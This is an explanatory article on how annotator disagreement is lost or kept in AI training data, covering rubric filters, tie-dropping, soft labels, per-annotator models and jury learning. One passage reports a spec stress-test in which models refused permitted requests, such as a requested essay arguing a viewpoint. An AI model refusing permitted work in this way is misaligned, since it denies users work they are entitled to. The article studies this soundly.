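- **Force a label.** If referral has a weight of 5 and practical help a weight of 3, "See a doctor" wins by 0.625 to 0.375. It will also win every similar comparison, however mild the headache. The weights look like a technical detail, but they settle a question on which careful people differ.
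- **Revise the rubric.** A new criterion could ask for a simple remedy and a list of symptoms that need a doctor. Neither original response meets it, but a better one could.

Revising the rubric produces the most useful training data, but someone has to notice the conflict first, and another case, such as a headache after a fall, might need another rule. A pipeline that automatically drops ties also removes the evidence that the rubric needs revising.

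Written criteria can also make ordinary choices look like errors. When the 21 principles did not conflict and at least one favoured a response, human annotators chose the other response 28.9% of the time in one dataset and 14.4% in the other. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* calls these choices arbitrary, and *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) compares them to misreading or ignoring a text. Both descriptions seem too harsh, because the annotators were not working from these principles. GPT-4o contradicted the principles less than 1% of the time, but it had also judged which response each principle favoured.

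### How rubric scores select training data

In training with rubrics, a language model grades each response by marking each criterion as met or not. *RubricHub* (2026) describes two uses for the scores. Developers can fine-tune a model on the highest-scoring response to each prompt, provided it exceeds a threshold, or use the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning. The first method excludes a prompt if none of its responses exceeds the threshold.

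Selecting training examples with a rubric can improve the resulting model. *3DCodeFactory* (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter model on examples of agents writing code for 3D graphics. The model scored 53.0 on a benchmark before training, 63.9 after training on randomly chosen examples, and 70.1 after training on examples selected by a rubric. Human evaluators confirmed defects in 87.2% of the runs that the rubric rejected as defective, so about one rejected run in eight was sound. The rubric was less accurate at predicting preferences. When it compared two runs at the same task, its choice matched people's 77.3% of the time.

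In *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Hong and colleagues (2026) compared ways of choosing preference pairs to train a model that answers questions about images. Choosing pairs by the outcome alone lowered the model's average score on three tests from 81.1 to 75.8, while choosing them by rubric raised it to 82.7. Their rules excluded many close cases because the preferred response had to meet nearly all the essential criteria, the rejected one had to have a definite flaw, and the two scores had to differ by a minimum margin.

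### Where examples drop out

Some examples drop out because nobody can write a clear rubric for them. *ARES* (2026) generates questions and rubrics from documents, which it selects for objectively checkable facts and clear standards such as numbers, dates or procedures. A medical guideline would pass this filter, but an essay on whether to leave a family business probably would not, even though people ask language models for such advice.

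Other examples drop out because graders give inconsistent or uninformative results. *Prosa* (2026), a benchmark of 1,000 questions from Brazilian users, began with rubrics for every question and the responses of 16 models. The researchers removed a rubric if all the models passed it or all failed it, according to at least two of three graders. They also removed a rubric if one grader's verdict changed when they repeated the same test three times. A question left without rubrics no longer counted towards the score.

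Discarding ties can remove even more examples. Franzone and colleagues compared 3,600 pairs of legal answers and discarded every tie, which left 1,220 pairs, about a third. Most of those ties may not reflect any disagreement. In half of the comparisons, the documents did not contain the answer, so responses were judged only on whether they declined to answer, and two that declined would tie. But two correct, complete and fully supported answers also tie, even if lawyers would disagree about which is better.

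A project can also remove individual criteria. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated method that compares how often a stronger and a weaker model meet each criterion, and removes the criterion if the weaker model's pass rate is more than 10 percentage points higher. This makes sense when the stronger model's answers are better, but the two models may also differ in policy. If the weaker model referred 80% of users with headaches to a doctor and the stronger one referred 60%, the method would delete the criterion on referral. The conflict between referral and practical help would then disappear from the rubric without anyone having decided it.

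The third reason for dropping an example is that its rubric score contradicts the recorded preference. In *OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a language model sees which response won and writes a rubric to explain why. The same model then compares the responses again using the rubric. If it picks the losing response, the researchers drop the example. *CDRRM* (2026) uses a similar check, and *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) either refines or discards a rubric that fails.

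This check can catch a badly written rubric, but it assumes that the recorded winner is right. If six of ten people preferred "Take an aspirin", a rubric that rewards practical help will pass and one that rewards referral will fail. The surviving rubric contains only reasons for the majority's choice. Liu and colleagues describe the recorded choices as human preferences, but reward models ranked the responses in two of their source datasets.

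Their eight-billion-parameter grader averaged 70.1 across several benchmarks, while the original model averaged 57.7 when it wrote and applied its own rubrics. That gain comes from the whole method, so it does not show how much the filter contributed.

*C2* (2026) keeps examples with misleading rubrics instead of deleting them. Its grader first classifies each rubric as helpful or misleading, and judges the responses without the rubric if it seems misleading. However, training still rewards the grader for choosing the recorded winner. Projects can also keep a record of what they exclude. The data released with *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) includes the original rubrics and counts of how many the researchers kept, repaired and excluded.

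### Prompts whose answers all score the same

Another filter operates during reinforcement learning. The model writes a group of answers to each prompt, and the training algorithm compares each answer's score with the others:

advantage = (score − group average) / (group standard deviation)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one of 16 answers is right, its advantage is about 3.9 and each wrong answer's is about −0.26. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

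*DAPO* (2025) describes a training method from ByteDance and academic partners that skips such prompts and draws new ones until the batch is full. The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 17,000 mathematics problems, with 16 answers per prompt. Skipping prompts raised the model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 contest from 42% to 50%. The researchers added this step after four other changes, so the gain may partly depend on those.

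If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that all 16 of its answers score the same is p¹⁶ + (1 − p)¹⁶. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) also calculates that the model must write an average of 1 / (p(1 − p)) − 1 answers to produce at least one right and one wrong.

| Success rate | Chance of being skipped with 16 answers | Average answers needed for a mixed group |
|---|---|---|
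| 0.5% | 92% | 200 |
| 2% | 72% | 50 |
| 10% | 19% | 10 |
| 50% | 0.003% | 3 |

A skipped prompt stays in the dataset and can contribute later if the model improves. But the model learns from a problem with a 2% success rate only about 28% of the times it comes up. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) instead has the model write more answers to harder prompts. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that skipping prompts held back improvement once accuracy had peaked and made training considerably more expensive.

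These prompts are hard to solve but not hard to label, since each contest problem has one right answer. Suppose instead that a model is classifying a comment that people disagree about, and it answers "offensive" 60% of the time. Its 16 answers will almost always include both labels, so the algorithm will almost never skip the comment. Training will then push the model towards whichever label the dataset records as correct.

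Rubric scores can make the two kinds of difficulty overlap. *RubricHub* uses the DAPO method with rubric scores as rewards. If the two criteria for the headache question have equal weight, and half of a model's answers recommend aspirin while the other half recommend a doctor, every answer scores 0.5. A rule that skips prompts with uniform scores would skip this one, even though the answers differ on the point people disagree about.

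Some projects also filter prompts by difficulty before training begins. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) ran a weaker and a stronger model 16 times on each question and dropped questions that the weaker model solved at least 15 times. For science questions, it also required the stronger model's success rate to be at least 50 percentage points higher, partly to avoid ambiguous examples. This second filter would probably remove many questions with disputed answers, because a stronger model has less of an advantage when the recorded answer is debatable. It would also remove an unambiguous question if the stronger model solved it 60% of the time and the weaker one 20%.

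### When people check a model's labels

Disagreement can also disappear before any filter runs. *The Consensus Trap*, Munir and colleagues' review of 346 papers, describes a shift in which people check labels suggested by a model instead of writing their own. It concludes that checkers are more likely to confirm a plausible suggestion than to do the extra work of disagreeing. When models produce millions of items, people can check only a sample.

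Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested how suggestions from a language model affected 410 annotators on tasks with several plausible answers. The suggestions did not make annotators faster, but did make them more confident. Annotators often adopted the suggestions, which significantly changed the distribution of labels. When the researchers used these labels to evaluate language models, the models' scores rose significantly, presumably at least partly because annotators had copied a model's answers.

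Suppose 60% of annotators would label a comment "offensive" and 40% would not. If a model suggests "offensive" and half of the 40% accept the suggestion, the split becomes 80 to 20, and the chance that five annotators are unanimous rises from 9% to 33%. An agreement filter would then keep many more of these comments and treat them as clear.

### Choosing items on which models disagree

Some projects look for disagreement instead of removing it. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) recommends running several models on the same task and checking the cases where their results differ. Agreement is weak evidence that an answer is correct, because models share training data and may make the same mistake. Disagreement is a good reason to look more closely, though both answers may be valid.

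Yu and colleagues used disagreement to choose the prompts for their preference data. They ran four models on a large collection of questions about images and kept only the questions on which the models did not reach a consensus. Such questions may be difficult, ambiguous or unusual. But the researchers then wrote criteria that left no room for subjective interpretation, so their method favours disagreements that facts can settle.

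*WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) describes how Duolingo, a language-learning company, used disagreement to correct old labels and improve its guidelines. The labels recorded what a short text implies about its speaker, such as whether the speaker is an adult or a vegetarian. The company had about 195,000 texts with inconsistent labels. Language experts used GPT-4o to help identify recurring reasons for the labels and wrote more detailed guidelines. They then compared a model's answers with the old labels and selected texts to relabel, including about twice as many where the two disagreed as where they agreed.

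Annotators made their own judgments before anyone considered the model's answers, which reduces the risk of annotators copying those answers. They flagged borderline cases, and the team clarified the guidelines when the same problem recurred. For example, "This is a vegetarian restaurant" no longer counts as evidence that the speaker is a vegetarian.

The revision changed some labels far more than others. For gender, kappa between the old and new labels was above 0.9 in Japanese and Italian but below 0.1 in English and Chinese. These figures probably overstate how much the whole collection would change, because the sample contained so many disagreements. The team kept borderline cases but gave each a single final label, so the dataset doesn't record how people differed on them.

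### Using disagreement to test written rules

Disagreement between models can also reveal problems in a model specification, or model spec, the document that describes how a company's models should behave. For *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that set two reasonable values against each other. In one, a user wants a paragraph promising the board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs.

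Twelve models answered each request, and a language model scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value. The researchers measured disagreement as the standard deviation of these scores for the value on which the models differed more. They then checked the answers of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published model spec. An answer failed if at least two of three graders judged it non-compliant or ambiguous.

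| Requests | All five models pass | All five models fail |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all 12 models | 39.3% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the OpenAI models | 17.9% | 5.1% |

The five OpenAI models all failed on 0.7% of requests when disagreement among them was low and 9.7% when it was high. Five very different answers would normally be expected to include at least one that follows the rules, so when all five fail, the rules may leave no acceptable answer. For some requests, helping broke a safety rule, while refusing broke the rule to assume that users have good intentions.

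Even at high disagreement, however, at least one model passed on about 90% of requests. Disagreement therefore helps find candidates for review but does not prove that a rule is faulty. It also misses problems that all the models share. For example, all the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, which the researchers considered a violation of the spec's rule about presenting any point of view.

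Sometimes very different answers all passed. When a user in a dangerous area asked how to build a weapon for self-defence, every model refused to explain how to make a gun, but only some suggested other ways to stay safe. The spec had no rule for telling the more useful refusals from the rest.

The graders also disagreed about what the rules meant. Of 5,000 answers, Claude 4 Sonnet judged 48.1% non-compliant or ambiguous, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each put about 36% in those categories. Fleiss's kappa was 0.42. The pairwise agreement rates imply that all three graders agreed on about 58% of answers, so a filter that required unanimity would have discarded the other 42%.

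Those discarded answers would have included some of the best evidence of unclear rules. In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science course that left out evolution and climate change, and a model wrote one. o3 accepted the course because it contained no false statements, but Claude 4 Sonnet rejected it because leaving out well-established theories made it less accurate. Zhang and colleagues recommend using cases like this to find where a spec needs clearer definitions or more examples. A new rule could make the graders agree, but its author would first have to decide whether an answer that leaves out evolution at the user's request can count as factual.

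## Training on all the labels instead of one

A developer can put off choosing between annotators' answers until after training. The model learns from every vote, and someone then decides how to act on its predictions. The main methods differ in what the model receives, what its loss compares and what it predicts:

| Method | Input | What the loss compares | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy per vote | The item | The prediction with one person's label at a time | Each label's share of the votes |
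| Soft labels | The item | The prediction with the vote shares | Each label's share of the votes |
| One output per annotator | The item | Each output with that annotator's label | A label for every annotator |
| Annotator embeddings | The item and a learned description of one annotator | The prediction with that annotator's label | A label for that annotator |
| Jury learning | The item, an annotator and the annotator's background | The prediction with that annotator's rating | The verdict of a group the user chooses |

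### Separate votes and soft labels

Suppose three annotators label a comment "offensive" and two label it "not offensive". The simplest method puts five copies of the comment in the training data, each with one person's label. Soft labels need only one copy, with the vote shares as its target. The loss is the cross-entropy

L = −Σ pₖ ln qₖ

where pₖ is the share of votes for label k and qₖ is the probability the model gives that label. If q is the predicted probability of "offensive", the loss for this comment is

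L = −0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q)

The slope of the loss, −0.6/q + 0.4/(1 − q), is zero when q is 0.6, so the best prediction is 0.6. If the model trains on only the majority label, the best prediction is 1.0, for the same reason that majority labels keep pushing reward scores apart.

The five copies have a total loss of 5L, so their best prediction is also 0.6. Training can still go differently, because the model sees one vote at a time. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) compared soft labels with single votes drawn at random during training. The two methods predicted the vote shares about equally well, and much better than majority labels or label smoothing did. But predictions got steadily worse the longer the model trained on the same draw.

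A model can learn the vote shares without getting worse at predicting the most common answer. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) found that models trained on soft labels were at least as accurate as models trained on single labels on three datasets of text and images. Their predictions were also closer to the annotators' votes, with KL divergence 32% lower on average.

A soft label does not record how many people voted. Votes of three to two and 60 to 40 give the same target, although the second is much better evidence that people are divided. *No Need to Sacrifice Data Quality for Quantity* (2024) suggests that models may do better still if training accounts for the number of votes.

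### Predicting each annotator's answer

Vote shares can't show whether the same people dissent each time. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, gave BERT a separate output layer for each annotator. All the layers use the same internal representation of the text. The loss for item i adds up the errors on the labels it received:

L = −Σₐ ln qₐ(yᵢₐ)

Here yᵢₐ is annotator a's label for item i, qₐ is the probability that a's output layer assigns to that label, and the sum covers only the annotators who labelled the item. For a new text, every annotator's output layer predicts a label, and the developer can take the majority label, count how many layers predict each label, or look at the prediction for one annotator.

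The researchers tested this approach on 27,665 social media posts, each labelled as hate speech or not by about three of 18 annotators. They compared it with BERT trained on majority labels and with 18 entirely separate models.

| Model | F1 on majority labels | F1 on individual labels | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 57.3 | n/a | 20.5 minutes |
| A separate model per annotator | 53.5 | 60.9 | 158.4 minutes |
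| A shared model with an output per annotator | 59.5 | 63.2 | 22.3 minutes |

The separate models probably did worst on majority labels because each could learn only from the posts its own annotator had labelled. The shared model learned about language from all the posts and took only two minutes longer to train than the ordinary one.

A separate layer for each annotator becomes impractical when there are thousands of them. *Beyond Majority Voting* groups annotators who tend to agree and trains one output per group. This took less compute and was more accurate than modelling each annotator individually.

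*You Are What You Annotate* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) instead represents each annotator by an embedding, a list of numbers that training adjusts. The model adds this embedding to its representation of the text, with a weight that depends on both, and predicts that annotator's label. A second embedding summarises the labels the annotator gave to other items, which captures habits such as often choosing "toxic". Together, the embeddings add less than 1% to the model's size.

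The embeddings improved results on six of eight datasets. On an emotion dataset, annotator embeddings raised accuracy on individual labels from about 63% to 66–70%, depending on the language model. Writing the annotator's ID next to the text instead lowered accuracy.

### Choosing whose judgments count

A predicted split of 60 to 40 does not tell a developer which side to take. In Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, the user makes that choice openly by deciding who sits on an imaginary jury. A moderator might fill twelve seats with six women and six men, or reserve four seats for Black women when a comment concerns a Black woman. (Some of the same researchers had earlier proposed scoring models against individual people.)

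The system draws annotators who fit the description, predicts how each would rate the comment and averages the predicted ratings. It repeats this with many sets of jurors and reports the median of the averages. It can also report how often the verdict changed from one jury to the next.

The researchers trained the model on 107,620 comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five of 17,280 annotators. A classifier that made one prediction for everyone missed individual ratings by 0.90 points on average. Adding the annotators' backgrounds, such as race, gender and politics, reduced the error to 0.81. Also identifying each annotator reduced it to 0.61, which was about two thirds of the total improvement. The error fell most for Black annotators, from an average of 1.12 to 0.65.

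The system can also find the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its verdict. Suppose a comment counts as toxic if its average rating is above 1, and the model predicts ratings of 0.6 from one group and 1.5 from another. A jury of eight people from the first group and four from the second averages 0.9. Giving one of the first group's seats to the second raises the average to 0.975, and giving it two raises the average to 1.05, so the comment now counts as toxic. Because changing only two of the twelve seats reverses the verdict, the comment deserves a closer look.

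Eighteen moderators of online communities designed juries for a hypothetical platform. Their juries had 2.9 times the proportion of non-White members and 31.5 times the proportion of non-binary members found among the original dataset's annotators. Using these juries changed 14% of classifications. That figure measures the effect of jury choice but not whether the new decisions were better. A user could choose a jury to get a preferred result, and Gordon and colleagues argue for the method only "in the hands of a well-intentioned actor".

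### Fourteen methods on six datasets

Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2026), in *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation*, ran the broadest comparison of training methods:

| Methods | How they use the votes |
|---|---|
| Majority labels | Keep the most common label |
| Separate votes | Include one copy of the item per vote |
| Soft labels | Use the vote shares as the target |
| Soft and majority labels | Train two outputs, one on each |
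| Every label once | Include one copy per different label, however many votes it got |
| Annotator ranking (two versions) | Give more weight to items whose annotators usually side with the majority |
| Annotator ensembles (two versions) | Predict each annotator's label, then combine the predictions |
| Direct optimisation (three versions) | Train on a measure of how well predictions match the votes |
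| Selected votes (two versions) | Learn only from the vote that the model finds least, or most, surprising |

Their six datasets covered hate speech about Brexit, offensive tweets, misogyny in Arabic tweets, natural language inference (ChaosNLI), moral sentiment and legal problems. The number of labels per item ranged from three for the Arabic tweets to 100 for ChaosNLI. The researchers trained small language models, with about 100 million parameters, on all six datasets and the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 on the English ones.

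The researchers used six scores. Accuracy and macro F1 compare predictions with the majority label. Macro F1 gives rare labels the same weight as common ones. The other four scores compare predictions with the annotators' vote shares. One is based on Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of the distance between two distributions, and another measures whether the model's entropy is high on the same items as the annotators'. The researchers created the last two, soft accuracy and soft macro F1.

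Soft accuracy is the overlap between the predicted and actual shares, averaged over items:

soft accuracy = (1/N) Σᵢ Σₖ min(pᵢₖ, qᵢₖ)

If people split 60 to 40 on a comment and the model predicts 90 to 10, the overlap is 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7. A prediction of 60 to 40 would score 1, and a prediction of 100 to 0 would score 0.6.

Soft F1 extends this to tasks in which an item can have several labels at once:

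soft F1 = 2 Σ min(p, q) / Σ (p + q)

Suppose 80% of lawyers say that a legal problem concerns housing and 50% say it concerns a dispute with neighbours, while the model predicts 60% and 70%. Soft F1 is 2 × (0.6 + 0.5) / (1.3 + 1.3), or about 0.85.

Separate votes and soft labels were the best methods overall. Counting the two halves of ChaosNLI separately, there were 78 combinations of dataset, model and score, and each method clearly beat majority labels in 68 of them. The exceptions reported by Kurniawan and colleagues follow a pattern:

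| Model and type of score | Separate votes beat majority labels | Soft labels beat majority labels |
|---|---|---|
| Small models, scored on the majority label | 12 of 14 | 12 of 14 |
| Llama 3, scored on the majority label | 7 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| Small models, scored on the vote shares | 25 of 28 | 28 of 28 |
| Llama 3, scored on the vote shares | 24 of 24 | 22 of 24 |

The case for training on all the labels is very strong if a developer wants to know how people's answers are split, but a large model may do just as well with majority labels if only the most common answer matters.

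The more elaborate methods rarely performed well enough to justify their complexity. Even those that optimized a score directly seldom beat training on separate votes and training on soft labels on that score. Training on separate votes worked especially well with Llama 3 on ChaosNLI, but it made the training data 100 times larger. Training longer on soft labels did not produce the same gain.

To check the scores, the researchers asked 18 lawyers to compare pairs of predictions about legal problems, then ranked the training methods by how often the lawyers preferred their predictions. For the small model, the correlation with this ranking was 0.80 for soft F1 and 0.79 for ordinary F1. For Llama 3, the correlations were 0.34 and 0.00, and no score's correlation was statistically significant. The lawyers also ranked Llama 3 higher when it was trained on majority labels than when it was trained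 on separate votes. This is only one dataset, but a better soft score does not guarantee that experts will prefer the predictions.

Soft scores also depend on the number of voters. If people split 70 to 30 on an item and a model predicts exactly that, its average soft accuracy will be only about 79% when three people vote and 83% when five do, because the shares recorded from so few votes are inaccurate.

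### The 2025 Learning With Disagreements task

Learning With Disagreements is a series of public competitions on predicting how annotators differ. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the third, in which 15 teams submitted predictions. The two tasks were to predict vote shares and to predict each annotator's answer. The table compares the lowest error on individual answers with the error from always predicting the most common label. For sarcasm and paraphrases, which used rating scales, error is the average distance between predicted and actual ratings, as a share of the scale.

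| Dataset | Items | Annotators | Lowest error | Always the most common label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 7,036 | 872 | 0.156 | 0.239 |
| Irony, in nine languages | 18,778 | 506 | 0.289 | 0.316 |
| Paraphrases | 500 | 4 | 0.080 | 0.362 |
| Natural language inference | 500 | 4 | 0.124 | 0.345 |

The teams did far better on the two datasets with four annotators. On irony, only the winning team significantly beat the simple guess. The small datasets also included annotators' written reasons for their labels. The best systems used these reasons, but few projects collect them.

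The top three teams predicted individual answers, then combined them into vote shares. The overall winner, Opt-ICL, fine-tuned a language model and gave it as many examples of an annotator's earlier labels as would fit in the prompt. These examples improved results greatly, while demographic details made almost no difference, though a team using a smaller model, RoBERTa, found nationality and ethnicity helpful.

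The second-placed team needed only ten examples per annotator. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that combining a language model's predictions for individual annotators gave competitive soft labels. Every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the competition did not show whether any system could predict a new annotator's answers.

### Where the methods break down

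Soft labels are unreliable when each item has few votes. With three annotators, the only possible shares are 0%, 33%, 67% and 100%, so a comment that splits people 70 to 30 cannot get an exact target. Kurniawan and colleagues' Arabic dataset had three labels per item and only about 1,000 items. On that dataset, training on separate votes beat training on majority labels on only one of the six scores, and training on soft labels did not beat it on either score based on the majority label.

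Having few votes per item matters less when there are many items. The moral sentiment dataset had 3.4 labels per item but about 18,000 items, and both methods beat training on majority labels on every score. A model can learn from the combined votes on similar texts even if the vote shares for each text are inaccurate. But the Arabic dataset differed in language as well as size, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

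Separate output layers need many labels from each annotator. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues also tested their model on emotions in Reddit posts, where six of the 82 annotators had labelled fewer than 100 training items. Fear appeared in only 1.6% of labels, and some layers had no positive examples. The model outperformed one trained on majority labels on two of six emotions. When the researchers kept only the 53 annotators with more than 1,000 labels, it did better on four, though the differences were small compared with the variation between runs.

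Xu and Jurgens note in their survey that embeddings work better with sparse data because annotators share most of the model. Deng and colleagues report gains of at least 4% on some datasets, including two that averaged only 24 and 41 items per annotator.

More labels can't help much if a person's answers are unstable, as they were for the people who judged the same responses again after three days. Even a perfect model of such a person's usual answers would often be wrong about a single answer.

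In *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition*, Yung, Ignatev and colleagues (2026) studied a task where this may be a serious problem. Annotators read two neighbouring passages and chose a connecting word to show the relation between them, such as cause or contrast. In one example, a man lowers a car window and heavy rain is falling. One annotator thought he lowered it despite the rain, and another thought the passages just described events happening at the same time.

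The researchers trained RoBERTa on about ten labels per item, using either five broad categories or 17 narrow ones. With five categories, a model with annotator embeddings predicted 84% of individual labels correctly, compared with 46% for a model trained on soft labels. With 17, the figures fell to 44% and 29%, and the model with embeddings was now worse than the soft-label model at predicting each category's share of the votes on all four measures. A model with one output per annotator predicted only 10% of individual labels correctly.

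A shortage of labels doesn't seem to explain the drop. Accuracy with 17 categories was almost the same for annotators with an average of 93 training items (43%) as for those with 540 (44%). It was much lower, at 25%, for people who often disagreed with the majority. The model learned that one annotator favoured contrast and another favoured cause, but it could not predict when two others would choose "no relation", a label they seemed to use whenever a passage was difficult.

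Yung and colleagues' evidence only partly supports their conclusion that difficult items make annotators inconsistent, which leaves no stable view for a model to learn. They examined 300 labels, of which 65% matched neither of the other two annotators' labels. They attributed these mismatches to real ambiguity in the text (31% of all labels), the mental demands of the task (15%), errors (11%) and the task's design (8%). Ambiguity was therefore about twice as common a cause as difficulty. The study also has no direct measure of inconsistency, because no annotator labelled the same item twice.

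### Costs and objections

Collecting more votes is expensive, so some projects ask a few annotators for probabilities instead. *Learning from Hard Labels with Additional Supervision on Non-Hard-Labeled Classes* (2025) points out that people find it hard to give accurate probabilities, and proposes adding to each ordinary label one piece of information about the labels the annotator didn't choose. But a project that already collects several votes per item can keep them at almost no extra cost.

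Keeping individual votes also lets later users see how much the choice of gold label matters. Riabi, Mouilleron and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Dataset Creation*, had linguists relabel French posts that a contractor had already labelled for calls to radical action. A classifier trained on the contractor's labels had an F1 of 65.7 when scored against those labels but 52.6 against majority labels.

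Privacy is a stronger objection, because a record of everything someone called hateful can reveal their politics or religion even without their name. Jury learning also needs details about annotators' backgrounds, and its interface lets users inspect a juror's past labels. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues recommend releasing individual labels only with consent and without names, and warn that annotators are easier to identify when the pool is small. Publishing only vote shares is less risky and is enough for soft labels, but not for predicting how individual annotators would label an example.

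The other common objection is that a product must take one action. Removal thresholds like those described earlier for different forums already turn a model's prediction into one action, and a developer who trains on all the votes can change the threshold later without retraining.

### What to do with a predicted split

Suppose a model predicts what share of a forum's moderators would call a comment offensive, and the forum treats a randomly chosen moderator's decision as correct. The forum assigns a penalty of 1 to leaving up an offensive comment, 3 to removing an acceptable one, and 0.5 to asking a moderator. If the predicted share is 60%, the expected penalty is 0.6 for leaving the comment up and 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for removing it. Both are higher than 0.5, so the forum should ask a moderator. It should leave up comments with a predicted share below 50% and remove those above about 83%. A model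 trained on majority labels might give the same comment a probability near 100%, and the forum would remove it automatically.

Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues suggest using predicted disagreement to decide when a model should abstain or send a post to a moderator. They measured disagreement by the variance of the predicted votes, which is 0 for a unanimous vote and 0.25 for an even split. The variance averaged 0.049 when their model matched the majority label and 0.170 when it didn't. The model still made some errors when its predicted votes were nearly unanimous, so a review queue based on variance would miss them.

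Predicting disagreement may not require a separate output for each annotator. A model trained only to predict the amount of disagreement did about as well as the one with an output per annotator.

The best response also depends on why people disagree. If a request is ambiguous, an assistant can ask the user what they meant. If a question has several defensible answers, it can present them with the reasons for each. In a study cited by Gordon and colleagues, people reviewed more contentious cases themselves when they were shown arguments for the competing options rather than only how opinions split. If the item is simply difficult, as many of the discourse passages were, an expert may be able to settle it. If people's values conflict, a person can read the surrounding conversation, apply the forum's policy and take responsibility for the decision, but examining the item more closely won't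 settle the conflict.

None of this works if the predicted split is wrong, and even reward models built to predict a spread of opinion often failed to identify divisive pairs. Before relying on the predictions, a developer can collect twenty or more votes on each of a random sample of new items and check whether people divide as predicted. The voters should come from the people the system will affect, because a model can predict its original annotators' votes well and still be wrong about everyone else's.
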